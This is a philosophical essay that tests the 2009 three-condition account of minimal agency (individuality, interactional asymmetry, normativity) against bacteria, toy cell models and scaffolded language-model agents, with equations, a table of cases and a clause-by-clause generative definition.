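# Individuality, Interactional Asymmetry and Normativity: Three Conditions for Minimal Agency, Tested on Language-Model Agents

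## What the question is and which ideas it needs

Minimal agency is the least a system must have to count as an agent, something that acts rather than something that events merely happen to. It does not require thought, language or consciousness. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions. An agent marks itself off from its surroundings, is the active source of its interactions with them, and regulates those interactions by norms of its own making. This account, called the 2009 definition here, came out of research on living cells and simple robots. A new kind of candidate appeared in 2023, when developers began to connect large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict how a text continues, to software tools and let them run over many steps with little supervision. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024)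 notes that Google, Apple and Microsoft have marketed such products as "agents".

A bacterium swims through water in which sugar is unevenly spread. It moves by turning its flagella, the thread-like propellers on its surface, and it changes how often they reverse direction according to whether the sugar around it has become stronger or weaker. It detects only these changes and has no map of the gradient, yet on average it ends up where there is more sugar. A language model connected to a code repository and told to repair a failing test opens files, edits a function, runs the test, gets an error message, and edits again until the test passes. Both activities look directed at something. The bacterium has nothing like an idea of sugar, whereas the language model can write a competent essay on sugar metabolism, so if cleverness made something an agent, only the language model would qualify.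 The question is what else might make either of them an agent, and not just a mechanism that an observer finds it convenient to describe as one.

### Earlier definitions of "agent"

In the 1990s, artificial intelligence researchers proposed several definitions of an agent, because they needed a name for both robots that moved about a room and programs that ran unattended. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment "through effectors". This is clear enough for a robot, which has cameras and wheels, but not for a program. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, and if taking input is sensing and giving output is acting, then every program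 is an agent. The definition therefore works only if we already know which inputs count as perception.

Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent more narrowly, as a system that belongs to an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that what it does now affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change what it next receives, and because it runs once and then lies idle until somebody calls it again. An ordinary spell checker does not qualify either, though one that corrected words during typing might. A thermostat does qualify, as they admit, and so does the bacterium.

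The thermostat is an obvious problem for Franklin and Graesser's definition, but the phrase "its own agenda" raises a worse one. They allow an agenda to be a drive that evolved in an animal or a goal that somebody else designed into a program. If a goal supplied by a designer counts as the system's own, the word "own" excludes very little, and the language model working on the failing test qualifies as an agent without further inquiry. Current usage has the same gap. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt how they act. That definition is workable for engineers, but it takes action for granted, and an account of agency has to explain what makes an occurrence an action. Barandiaran and colleagues make the same objection to most of the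 definitions they collect, arguing that sensing, acting and having a goal need explaining as much as agency does.

Russell and Norvig anticipated this objection. They offered the concept as "a tool for analyzing systems" and did not intend it to sort everything that exists into agents and non-agents. This is a fair defence of a textbook definition, because a designer only needs to know whether describing a system in terms of sensors and effectors helps with the design. But it also means that the definition was not intended to answer the question about the bacterium and the language model.

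Barandiaran and colleagues start from what the older definitions of agency share, which they describe as "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in a particular environment. They derive the three conditions from this phrase. There must be a system, it must do something by itself, and it must do so according to a norm. The difficulty is defining "itself" without relying on an observer to decide what the system is and what it is for.

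### What enactive cognitive science contributes

The 2009 definition draws on enactive cognitive science, an approach to the mind that Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch launched in 1991 with *The Embodied Mind*. Enactivists hold that cognition depends on the living body, and they have a specific account of what a living body is.

The account begins with autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Varela developed in the 1970s to describe the living cell. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, explain it using the cell's membrane. The membrane keeps the catalysts of the cell's chemistry from drifting apart, which would slow or stop the reactions. Those reactions in turn produce the components that repair the membrane as it decays. The cell's organisation thus keeps regenerating itself while matter and energy constantly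 pass through. A clock does not do this, because its parts do not make one another.

In 1979 Varela generalised the idea under the name of autonomy, so that it could cover the nervous system and the immune system as well. The word has nothing to do here with its engineering sense of working without supervision. Di Paolo and Thompson describe a procedure for finding an autonomous system. A scientist watches a number of processes and interferes with them one at a time. If she turns the dial of a thermostat, the room settles at a different temperature, but regulation of the temperature continues. If she unplugs the air conditioner, regulation stops. She draws an arrow from one process to another only where interfering with the one makes the other stop, because only then does the one enable the other. After enough interventions she may find a network in which every process has an arrow coming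 in from another member and an arrow going out to another member. In symbols, with *q* → *p* for "*q* enables *p*", a set *S* of processes has this property when every *p* in *S* has some other *q* and *r* in *S* such that *q* → *p* and *p* → *r*. Enactivists call it operational closure. (Two unconnected cells, lumped together, would satisfy the formula too, so the word "network" has to carry the further demand that the processes hang together.)

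A closed network can still depend on things outside it. A plant needs sunlight, but the sun does not depend on the plant, so the sun is part of the plant's environment and not part of the plant. Di Paolo and Thompson also insist that although the scientist chooses which processes to look at, she does not choose whether they form a closed network. She could miss the loop in a cell by ignoring the membrane, but she could not create a loop by choosing what to look at. This claim is important because it allows a system to have a boundary that nobody has drawn for it.

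Operational closure alone is too easy to satisfy. Di Paolo and Thompson mention cellular automata, grids of squares that a computer updates by simple rules, in which the resting state of each square depends on the resting state of others. These squares form a closed network, but a trivial one. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add precariousness, which means that each process in the network would stop or run down if the rest of the network no longer sustained it. Closure doesn't guarantee this, because a process that the network enables may also have outside support that would keep it going without the network. Everything material wears out in the end, so the test is whether a process can continue without this particular network, not whether it will last for ever. An autonomous system, in the enactive sense, is both operationally closed and precarious, so its own activity keeps its parts from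 running down.

Viability conditions and adaptivity help explain how a self-sustaining system can have a stake in what happens to it. Viability conditions are the limits within which the system can continue to exist, such as the temperatures, concentrations and rates of supply that a cell can survive. Autopoiesis alone distinguishes only between a system that is within its limits and one that has disintegrated. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, point out that a merely autopoietic system could persist only in extremely stable surroundings, as some bacteria do inside other organisms. Adaptivity, which Di Paolo (2005) introduced in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, is the capacity to register a drift towards the limits and counteract it before the system reaches them. A cell may do this internally, by changing its metabolism, or it may change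 its relation to its surroundings by swimming away. In Di Paolo's account, such an action begins when the cell senses a negative tendency and an adaptive mechanism switches on, and it ends when the tendency reverses and the mechanism switches off.

Once a bacterium has adaptivity, sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, regardless of anyone's opinion. Whether that value guides its swimming is an empirical question. For decades researchers assumed that bacteria follow chemical gradients in the same way whether they are hungry or full. Di Paolo and Thompson cite evidence that this assumption often fails. In some species, chemicals that resemble a food but that the cell cannot digest do not attract it, even though they excite its chemical sensors. If the swimming were only a reflex of the sensors, these chemicals would attract the cell too. The assumption does not always fail, which is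 why the model agent in the 2009 paper is specifically a bacterium whose steering depends on its metabolism.

None of this requires an agent to have a metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues also apply autonomy to patterns of brain activity, loops of perception and movement, and social habits, provided that the processes sustain one another and would stop without that support. On their view, life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. We therefore can't rule out a language model as an agent just because it has no metabolism, and have to examine how it works.

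### The parts of a scaffolded agent

The central component is the bare model, a trained language model with nothing added, which turns an input text into an output text. It handles text as tokens, chunks that average about four characters in English. Given the words "Elephants don't play", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step then picks one, perhaps "chess", and appends it to the input, and the model processes the longer text to produce the next token. This repeats until the sampling step picks a token that marks the end or the text reaches its maximum length.

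The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. It was 2,048 tokens in GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that Barandiaran and Almendros use as their worked example, and is far larger in current models. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers it computes with, and using the model doesn't change them. The model keeps no trace of a reply once it ends, so it can answer a follow-up question sensibly only because the surrounding software resends the earlier conversation. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

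The software around a language model is its scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. It assembles the prompt, interprets the model's output, calls tools and keeps track of the state of the task. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. A scaffolded agent is a language model and its scaffold running on a task over many steps.

In one cycle of the earlier repair job, the scaffold writes a text containing general instructions, a description of the available tools and the developer's request, and passes it to the model. The model's output includes a request, in a fixed format, to run the test suite with certain settings. So far, the system has only produced text. The scaffold then recognises the format, runs the tests on a real machine and adds the error message to the end of the text. It calls the model again on the whole text, and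 the next output may be a command to open the file named in the error message. This repetition is the control loop. After ten rounds, what the system has "learned" about the bug consists of the text the scaffold has kept and any changes the tools have made to the files. When the text is about to exceed the context window, the scaffold can replace old parts with a summary or move them to a memory store, typically files or a database, and later retrieve what looks relevant. The run ends under a stopping rule, which may be an output without a tool request, a limit on steps or cost, or an outside signal that the task is over.

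*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a system that shows how these parts divide in practice. It has four components: a small controlling script, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a client program that carries actions to the environment and saves what comes back, and a Linux workspace that persists between calls. The script does no problem-solving. It sends the first prompt, and whenever Codex returns control, it resumes the same conversation with a reminder of the goal unless the session is over. The environment determines when a session has ended, not Codex or the script. Codex is itself a scaffolded agent, since one call to it can include many calls to the model. One scaffold therefore sits inside another, which makes it a little hard to say where "the agent" stops.

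Rodionov then altered a single instruction so that it encouraged Codex to stop and report when it met difficulties. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, rose by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points across four configurations. The change also raised computing costs and made little consistent difference on command-line tasks. The experiment does not establish whether the gain came from better use of information or from more computation, but it does show that the system's persistence depends partly on instructions outside the model.

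Barandiaran and Almendros sort the additions that turn a chatbot into a would-be agent into five kinds, which developers usually combine:

- Memory: the scaffold stores and reorganises summaries of earlier text, much as a person keeps a notebook or a to-do list.
- Planning: a prompt tells the model to split a goal into smaller steps, write the steps down and then follow them. In more elaborate versions the model generates a tree of alternative plans and compares them.
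- Self-evaluation: the model receives its own previous output with a request to find and correct the mistakes. Developers now train much of this, and of planning, into "reasoning" models, so that it no longer depends on a special prompt.
- Tools: the scaffold connects the model to programming consoles, web browsers, search engines and other services. Since November 2024 many of these connections have used the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic.
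- Several agents together: instances of a model divide the work, criticise one another's results and choose among them.

Every item on this list changes what goes into the context or what happens to the output. These additions make the system more capable, but it remains open whether they also give it anything like the bacterium's self-sustaining network with limits of its own.

### The three conditions and the evidence on them

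The 2009 definition uses two more terms. Coupling is the mutual influence between a system and its environment over time, and modulation is a change that the system makes to the conditions of that coupling. The conditions are then these:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its environment by its own activity, without an observer drawing the line.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system, and not typically the environment, modulates how the two are coupled.
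- Normativity: the system regulates its interaction by norms that it generates itself, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

Not everyone accepts that an agent must meet all three conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that if the mind is a matter of processing information about the world, as one long-standing school in philosophy and cognitive science holds, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks agency requires the ability to act without outside control, and he describes systems like GPT as "agency without intelligence". The dispute is therefore partly about which concept of agency to use, and no experiment will settle that part.

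Several kinds of evidence bear on the other parts. Philosophers can test the conditions against cases on which most people agree, such as a tremor, which nobody calls an action. Researchers can use formal measures to check whether a boundary or a source of influence can be found in the data or was put there by the analyst. Computer simulations that try to build artificial systems meeting the conditions bear on whether anything non-living could meet them. Analysis of how language models and their scaffolds work can trace where a goal, or the start of an episode of activity, comes from. In controlled experiments, researchers vary a prompt, a goal or a tool and compare what the system then does. Records of agents in everyday use cover longer and messier stretches of activity, with far less control over causes. Following an argument by Rohde and John Stewart, Barandiaran and colleagues hold that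 behaviour alone is a much weaker ground for calling something an agent than a study of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Someone who agrees with Floridi that independent action is enough has less reason to study the mechanism.

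## Conceptual argument: three conditions and the cases that separate them

People ordinarily distinguish actions from mere events. Barandiaran and colleagues look for conditions that reproduce this distinction, and they treat the result as a proposal that models and experiments may force them to revise. Cases can show that a definition includes something that plainly isn't an agent or excludes something that plainly is, but they can't prove the definition right. They are weakest as evidence where usage is unsettled, as it is for software.

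### Individuality

A system has to exist before anyone can ask what it does. In a uniform gas, nothing stands out from its surroundings. Most of the world is less uniform, which creates the opposite problem, because an observer can draw a boundary around almost any collection of things and needs a reason to prefer one boundary to the others.

One reason to treat several things as a unit is usefulness. A table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace", a handy word for anyone furnishing an office, but nothing pulls them together, and the workplace does nothing to distinguish itself from the rest of the room. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that physical cohesion, though it seems a better reason, does not settle what belongs to a system either. Hooks and pins hold a clock together, but whether the winding key is part of it depends on what the clock is for, which is telling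 somebody the time. Gravity keeps planets near their star, but astronomers decide by convention what belongs to a planetary system. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) adds that a rock or a planetary system stays as it is indefinitely unless something disturbs it, so its persistence does not depend on any activity of its own. Robots are usually called agents on grounds that would also apply to a clock, because their parts hold together and the whole performs a function that a designer finds useful.

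The philosopher Hans Jonas contrasted the identity of artefacts with that of living things. A clock has an identity because people give it one, which they can do only because they remember the clock and share customs about what counts as the same clock. In a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, Jonas calls the artefact's identity "the function of another identity", that of the people who remember it. Those people can't get their own identity in the same way, or they would need further people to give it to them. Living things, he concluded, have an identity "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

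Jonas's contrast between a stone and an organism helps to explain what owning an identity could mean. *Projection or encounter?* (Hverven and Netland, 2021), a study of his philosophy of biology, presents his view that a stone is the same stone as yesterday because it consists of the same material. An organism's matter keeps changing, so its sameness must lie in its form. The organism has to achieve this unity, and it can fail to. Jonas had the idea early, describing life in the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944* as an organising form "which has itself for a goal".

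Barandiaran and colleagues use this contrast to build a regress argument. If a system counts as an individual only when an observer draws its boundary, then the observer, who is also an agent and therefore an individual, needs a second observer to draw its own boundary, and so on without end. An entity that distinguishes itself from its surroundings would stop the regress, so they make self-distinction a condition of agency.

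I think the argument is sound but proves less than the condition requires.

The regress shows that not every agent can owe its boundary to an observer. It could still be that people and bacteria have their own identities, robots borrow theirs from people, and all of them are agents. To exclude the robots, one has to add the premise that agency is a single phenomenon that a single account should explain. That premise is reasonable for a science of agency, since an account that explains a robot's agency by pointing to its user has yet to explain the user's. But someone who regards "agent" as a label we apply for our own purposes will not accept it. McGann (2014) starts from the 2009 conditions and asks, in *Situated Agency*, whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or a term that people ascribe. A scaffolded agent certainly has a borrowed identity, because developers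 decide what the product includes, but the regress alone doesn't show that a borrowed identity is insufficient for agency.

Barandiaran and colleagues allow that an agent can have its own identity and still need other agents and a suitable environment to develop and survive. They also regard individuality as something an agent keeps producing, partly through its actions, so its boundary is never finished. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) points out that this boundary is harder to find when people think with the help of tools or one another.

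### Interactional asymmetry

An individual exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings whether or not it does anything. "The sun rises" has the grammar of an action, but we don't mean that the sun acts. Barandiaran contrasts the agent with the patient, which undergoes what happens to it. A person blown over by the wind is a patient in this sense, unlike a person who jumps.

Barandiaran and colleagues examine energy and statistical influence as more tractable stand-ins for causation in defining interactional asymmetry. The obvious definition is that an agent causes what it does, but causes are hard to identify where everything affects everything else.

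On the energy criterion, an act is a movement that the system powers. A cell that pumps ions across its membrane uses energy it has gathered, whereas a cell that bursts because water floods in does not. The criterion also fits cases where a small signal prompts a large movement. Barandiaran notes that a whispered word, which carries about a billionth of a joule, may lead millions of people to travel to another country, while pushing them there would take a billion joules or more. The travellers supply the energy, which is part of why we say that they travel. A gliding bird, however, flies towards a target while the wind does nearly all the work, with only slight wing movements from the bird. If acting meant powering the movement, the bird would not be acting. One can reply that the small wing movements cause the flight to the target. That seems right, but "cause" then no longer means "source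 of energy".

Researchers measure statistical influence by recording how the states of a system and its environment change, and calculating how far the past of one helps to predict the other. If changes inside the system regularly precede changes outside it, the system counts as the source. The counterexample is two people, one who dives off a cliff into the sea and one who falls off it. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, so the records look almost the same except for a split second at the top. The usual methods also assume that the data's statistical properties stay constant and that interactions are close to linear, and neither assumption is safe for animals.

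The bird is the more damaging counterexample, because no improvement in measurement would show it supplying the energy for its flight. The problem with the diver is practical. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that a large sample of nearly identical jumps might reveal the difference statistically, and in their conclusion they call for research on how energetic and statistical measures relate to their preferred criterion.

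That criterion is modulation, which they describe as weaker than causation but less problematic. The diver's muscles do not make the body fall. They change the conditions under which it interacts with the world, from standing on rock to free fall, and gravity does the rest. The bird similarly sets the angle of its wings, and with it what the wind will do. In symbols:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

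Δp = H_T(S), where p ⊂ Q

- S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment, and dS/dt and dE/dt are the rates at which they change.
- F and G are the rules that give those rates. Both rules take both states as input, so each side affects the other.
- Q is the set of conditions and constraints under which all this happens, including those inside each system. For the diver it contains gravity, the build of the body and the solid rock underfoot.
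- p is a part of Q (the sign ⊂ means "is a subset of"), namely the part that the agent can change at the time, and Δp is a change in it.
- H is the rule that gives this change, and its only input is the agent's state. T is the interval during which the rule applies.

The equations for dS/dt and dE/dt are symmetric between agent and environment. The equation for Δp breaks this symmetry, because E does not appear in it and there is no matching equation in which the environment sets p. The Δp equation holds only during T, since an agent need only modulate the interaction repeatedly, not all the time. In an extreme case, it may only be able to break off an interaction. The effect of a change in p depends on the rest of Q, so the same leap that takes the diver into the sea produces a small hop on a lawn. The environment may occasionally alter p, as when a cliff edge crumbles, so the condition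 is only that it typically does not.

Later writers often describe asymmetry as the ability to initiate actions. *Agency in the Age of AI* does so, and *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) treats it as especially important for explaining how an act begins. The equations support a weaker claim, that environmental influences must reach p by way of the agent's state. H takes S as its input, and S is partly a product of E, so the sight of the water may well have prompted the diver to jump. A modeller could also list p among the ordinary variables, which would restore the symmetry. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this is often the modeller's choice, but they hold that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, cannot readily be treated this way.

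### An illustration: the leaking cell

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell holds 8 units of a nutrient. The water outside holds 2, and there is so much of it that the level stays at 2 whatever the cell does. The cell needs at least 4 units to keep going. The nutrient leaks out through channels in the membrane, and the leak is faster when the difference between inside and outside is larger:

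dS/dt = p(E − S)

S is the amount inside, E is the 2 units outside, and p measures how open the channels are. With p = 0.5 per minute, the cell at first loses 0.5 × 6 = 3 units a minute. The loss slows as the difference shrinks, and the amount left after t minutes is

S(t) = 2 + 6e^(−pt)

This reaches 4 when e^(−pt) = 1/3, at t = ln 3 / p, or roughly 1.1 / p. With p = 0.5, the cell lasts about 2.2 minutes. If it closes most of its channels at the start, so that p = 0.05, it lasts about 22 minutes.

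Because the outside level is constant, dE/dt = 0. Q contains p along with everything else that affects the leak, such as the temperature and the area of the membrane. Closing the channels gives Δp = −0.45. The nutrient still drifts from higher to lower concentration, and the cell pushes none of it back. But the cell has slowed the leak and lasts ten times as long, much as the bird changes how the wind affects it.

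The cell may also act late. If the channels close only when the store has fallen to 5, H is −0.45 at that moment and 0 at all others. The store takes about 1.4 minutes to fall from 8 to 5 and another 8.1 to fall from 5 to 4, so the cell has about 9.5 minutes in all. In that time the water may grow richer, or the cell may swim somewhere better.

### Normativity

A person with Parkinson's disease has a tremor in one hand. The person is an individual, and the movement comes from the body rather than from a push, yet nobody would call the tremor something the person does. Barandiaran puts epileptic attacks in the same class. Such movements seem to lack a standard to meet. Barandiaran and colleagues call this standard a norm or a goal, using the two words interchangeably for minimal agents.

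A norm is something that a system ought to meet but can fail to meet, so laws of nature can't provide the standard. If a planet strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers would conclude that they had the masses or the law wrong, not that the planet had done badly.

The leaking cell separates modulation from regulation, which is modulation that serves a norm. Suppose its channels swing between 0.5 and 0.05 in step with some internal chemical rhythm, regardless of how much nutrient is left. The rhythm is part of the cell's state, so the equation for Δp holds and the cell modulates its leak. It will outlast a cell whose channels stay open, but only by luck. If the level outside rose to 10, the same rhythm would keep slowing the flow of food into the cell. Another cell might close its channels when its store is running down towards 4 and open them when the water outside is richer than the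 inside. This cell regulates its leak, because its changes depend on how its state compares with what it needs.

The three equations don't include the number 4, so they can hold whatever the norm's origin, and even if there is no norm. Every figure would be the same if the cell were replaced by a laboratory tank that leaks through a valve, with a controller that an engineer has set to narrow the valve at 5 units and sound an alarm at 4. When the tank's level drops to 3, the tank, valve and controller all still work normally, and the level is too low only by the engineer's standard, which could have been 6. The cell's limit doesn't depend on anyone's choice, because below 4 the reactions that rebuild its membrane and channels run down, and before long there are no channels left to close. Barandiaran describes the limits of a simple protocell, a chemical precursor of living cells, in a similar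 way. Its membrane has to admit food slowly enough to avoid bursting and fast enough to keep the reaction cycle running.

This is why Barandiaran and colleagues don't count a standard that an observer applies on the system's behalf. Later accounts can easily omit this restriction. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a typology of AI products, summarises normativity as behaviour "guided by specific goals or objectives" and makes it one of four conditions for "agenticness". The tank meets the normativity condition under that wording. Applying the 2009 condition to the repair job requires finding out whether "the test passes" is more like the cell's 4 or the engineer's.

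A norm that comes from outside can still count. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that people take many norms from their society. Such a norm counts when the individual has internalised it, acts on it, and feels some effect of success or failure, for example on a socially constructed identity. So whether a goal counts depends both on where it came from and on what happens to the system if the system fails to meet it.

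A sceptic may reply that the "ought" in the cell is our own contribution. It is a chemical fact that the cell falls apart below 4, but the claim that this is bad for the cell goes beyond chemistry. Jonas, who read metabolism as a kind of concern for one's own being, faced the same charge, which Hverven and Netland discuss. The philosopher Renaud Barbaras objects that nothing in the outward process justifies inferring an inner striving, and Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward consider the approach anthropomorphic and contrary to science. Hverven and Netland answer for Jonas that natural science leaves out purposes as a rule of method, not because it has discovered that there are none. They add that anyone who argues that purposes are unreal is pursuing a purpose in doing so. They acknowledge that this argument covers only human beings, so they extend it by appealing to evolution, which makes it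 unlikely that purpose appeared fully formed in a single species. This shifts the burden of proof but does not establish that other organisms have purposes. They also fault Jonas for grading the purposiveness of other organisms by their likeness to us.

The 2009 condition can be met with less than Jonas wanted. It needs a difference between a limit whose breach destroys the system and a limit whose breach leaves it intact. A chemist could establish that difference for the cell and the tank without deciding whether a cell cares about anything. Readers who think a norm requires caring will still regard talk of a bacterium's norms as metaphor.

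### The table of cases

Barandiaran and colleagues try out the conditions on five cases. One of them is passive osmosis, in which water or dissolved substances drift across a cell's membrane without any help from the cell. Their verdicts, with the reasons in brief, are these:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No: the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
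| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes: it makes and maintains itself, membrane included | No: the flow is plain physics, and the cell's organisation does not cause it | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell, for instance by balancing its sugar level | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes: the body makes and maintains itself | Yes: the body powers and generates the movement | No: the movement answers to no norm of the person's own | No |
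| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes: it makes and repairs itself | No: the mother drives the interaction | Yes: the warmth keeps its temperature within the limits it needs | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism influences its steering | Yes: it makes and maintains itself, membrane included | Yes: it powers and generates the movement | Yes: it regulates its swimming from within, in the service of self-maintenance | Yes |

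A case isolates a condition when it fails that condition and meets the others. Going by the verdicts, the osmotic cell and the kitten isolate asymmetry, and the tremor isolates normativity. No case isolates individuality, because the gas fails all three conditions. The reasons behind the verdicts separate the conditions less cleanly.

The table's "yes" for normativity during osmosis depends on the flow doing the cell good. But if a harmful flow bursts the cell, the cell has surely failed by its own standard, and the possibility of failure was supposed to be the mark of a norm. The table therefore records whether the norm is satisfied, not whether there is one. The text also defines normativity as regulation according to a norm, and the cell in this case regulates nothing. The kitten's "yes" has the same weakness. Both creatures have norms, but neither regulates the interaction by them, so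 on the stricter definition they fail normativity as well as asymmetry.

The kitten example also works only if the kitten is unusually passive. Newborn kittens cry and crawl towards warmth, and a kitten that brings its mother over by crying has changed how the two interact. The same paper's example of a doctor operating on a patient works better, at least if the patient is under anaesthetic.

The tremor gets a "yes" for asymmetry because the body is the "energetic and dynamic source" of the movement. But the gliding bird and the diver were meant to discredit energy and dynamic influence as criteria. It is unclear whether the tremor modulates the coupling, since a shaking hand moves without obviously changing the conditions of its interaction with the world. The paper also requires that the agent drive itself as a whole, with no internal module setting it off. A tremor arises from a fault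 in particular movement circuits, so it fails asymmetry by this test. The ambiguity persists in Barandiaran's 2025 restatement, which grants a tornado genuine "causal asymmetry" because of its destructive power, but denies that it is a full agent because it can do nothing to survive a change in the weather. In the equations, however, flattening a town changes E, not p.

The cell with rhythmic channels comes closer to isolating what the tremor was meant to isolate. It is an individual, it changes the conditions of its leak, and it has a norm, since it needs its 4 units. But it doesn't change those conditions in order to meet that need. So living things in such cases usually lack regulation, and hardly ever the norm itself.

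Even the bacterium passes fairly narrowly. It steers with a specialised subsystem, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem which follows a fixed norm, whatever the state of the whole, acts on the agent as an outside constraint. In their table, the bacterium passes because its metabolism influences the steering. They leave open the status of a reflex, which may be useful although its mechanism works independently of the rest of the organism. It isn't obvious from the 2009 conditions whether someone whose hand jerks back from a hot stove has acted.

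### Are the conditions necessary, sufficient and independent?

Barandiaran and colleagues claim that each condition is necessary and that no two are enough without the third. They also claim that individuality is a precondition of the other two, because without an individual, nothing could be the source of an interaction or have a norm.

If that is right, asymmetry and normativity cannot occur without individuality, so no example could show that the two are insufficient without it. This explains the gap in the table. The strict definition of normativity has a similar effect. To regulate is to modulate in the service of a norm, so any system that regulates its interactions already meets the asymmetry condition. The three conditions then reduce to one, that a system regulate its interactions by norms of its own. This would not much trouble Barandiaran and colleagues, who say that the requirements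 support one another and point to one underlying form of organisation, which their formal definition describes. The list is still useful because it breaks a hard question into parts that investigators can study separately.

The claim that individuality comes before the other conditions is open to dispute. The tank satisfies the equation for Δp if S includes the controller's state, even though an engineer chose the tank's boundary. So modulation, as the equations define it, can occur in a system whose identity comes entirely from someone else. Individuality comes first only if "doing something by itself" requires a self that nobody else has marked out, and the regress was meant to establish that requirement but did not quite do so. Someone who accepts that individuality comes first can stop assessing a language-model agent once it fails that condition, without studying its tool calls or goals,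 but someone who rejects the claim will still want to know how the agent does on asymmetry and normativity.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that the three conditions are jointly sufficient because no further condition seems necessary to match our intuitions, and because they find it very hard to conceive of a system that meets all three and is not an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros repeated the claim in 2024, again with the bacterium in its sugar gradient as the model case. This kind of argument is only as strong as the search for counterexamples, and the original paper itself raises a candidate, the protective reflex. Requiring the whole agent to take part would exclude the reflex, but that requirement appears in the commentary on the three conditions rather than in the conditions themselves.

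Whether the three conditions are sufficient also depends on which level of agency is meant. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* sorts agency into levels and observes that philosophical discussions of morality and free will normally assume the fourth. Nobody claims that the bacterium reaches that level, and Barandiaran and colleagues call their definition one of minimal agency because they don't expect it to fit every legitimate use of the word "agency".

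*A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) sets a different minimum for agency. It credits the 2009 conditions with including bacteria, which more traditional accounts leave out, but it builds its own account on minimal notions of representation, modelling and normativity. It takes modelling to be the hallmark of agency: "the more complex the model, the more complex the agent". On this view, a system that met the three conditions without modelling anything would not be an agent. The two accounts may well agree about the bacterium, which registers whether the sugar around it is increasing, so it might be said to model its surroundings in a very thin way. They are more likely to disagree about a language model, because training on text gives it an elaborate model of something, whether or not it has any norm of its own.

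## Conceptual argument: the kind of organisation that meets all three

An investigator can use the three conditions to judge an existing system, as in the table of cases, but they don't explain what sort of thing could meet them or why one thing should meet all three. Similarly, a list of symptoms helps a doctor recognise an illness without explaining what causes the symptoms or why they occur together. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore add what they call a generative definition. It names a type of organisation, and the three conditions should follow from how that organisation works.

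To avoid the circularity of the older definitions, the generative definition refers only to processes, the dependence of one process on another, constraints, and the maintenance of processes over time. Barandiaran and colleagues modelled it on the simplest living cells but left out the chemistry.

### The definition, clause by clause

In the short form of the definition, an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment according to norms that come from its own viability conditions. In the full form, a system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if all five clauses hold.

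| Clause | Requirement | A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient | Condition it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure (1.1) | S is a network in which each process depends on another member, enables another member, and would run down without the network | The cell's reactions supply one another with materials and catalysts, and build the membrane that holds them together | Individuality |
| Environment (1.2) | E consists of the outside processes that can affect S and that S affects | Sugar reaches the cell, and the cell uses it up | None by itself: it fixes what S interacts with |
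| Dependence (1.3) | S needs certain conditions, which S specifies and which depend on E | The cell's own metabolism determines that it needs sugar, and how much | Normativity, together with closure |
| Modulation (2.1) | S alters the constraints that determine C | The cell changes how often its flagella reverse | Interactional asymmetry, together with adaptivity |
| Adaptivity (2.2) | The alteration helps to maintain some of the processes in S | The cell spends more time where sugar is plentiful, which keeps its reactions going | Interactional asymmetry, together with modulation |

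The closure clause combines operational closure with precariousness. Barandiaran illustrates it with a protocell that runs on three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and M is a molecule that assembles into a membrane around the others. Food and waste are outside the system because the loop neither makes food nor needs waste. One trip round the loop converts one F into one W, one M and an extra A. If something blocks the reaction that turns B into C and M, soon no C remains to combine with the food, so nothing replaces the A that the first reaction uses up. The membrane decays too, and the remaining molecules drift apart.

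Norms come from the same dependencies, since each way the loop can fail, such as a shortage of B, corresponds to a specific norm.

Some patterns sustain themselves without meeting this standard. When a layer of liquid is heated enough from below, it forms rolling convection cells, and the overall pattern helps keep the molecules moving in step. But every molecule contributes in the same way, so Barandiaran finds it hard to speak of an organisation with distinct parts. The cells also cannot control the heat they depend on, and they vanish when it stops. They fail at least the modulation clause, and probably the closure clause too.

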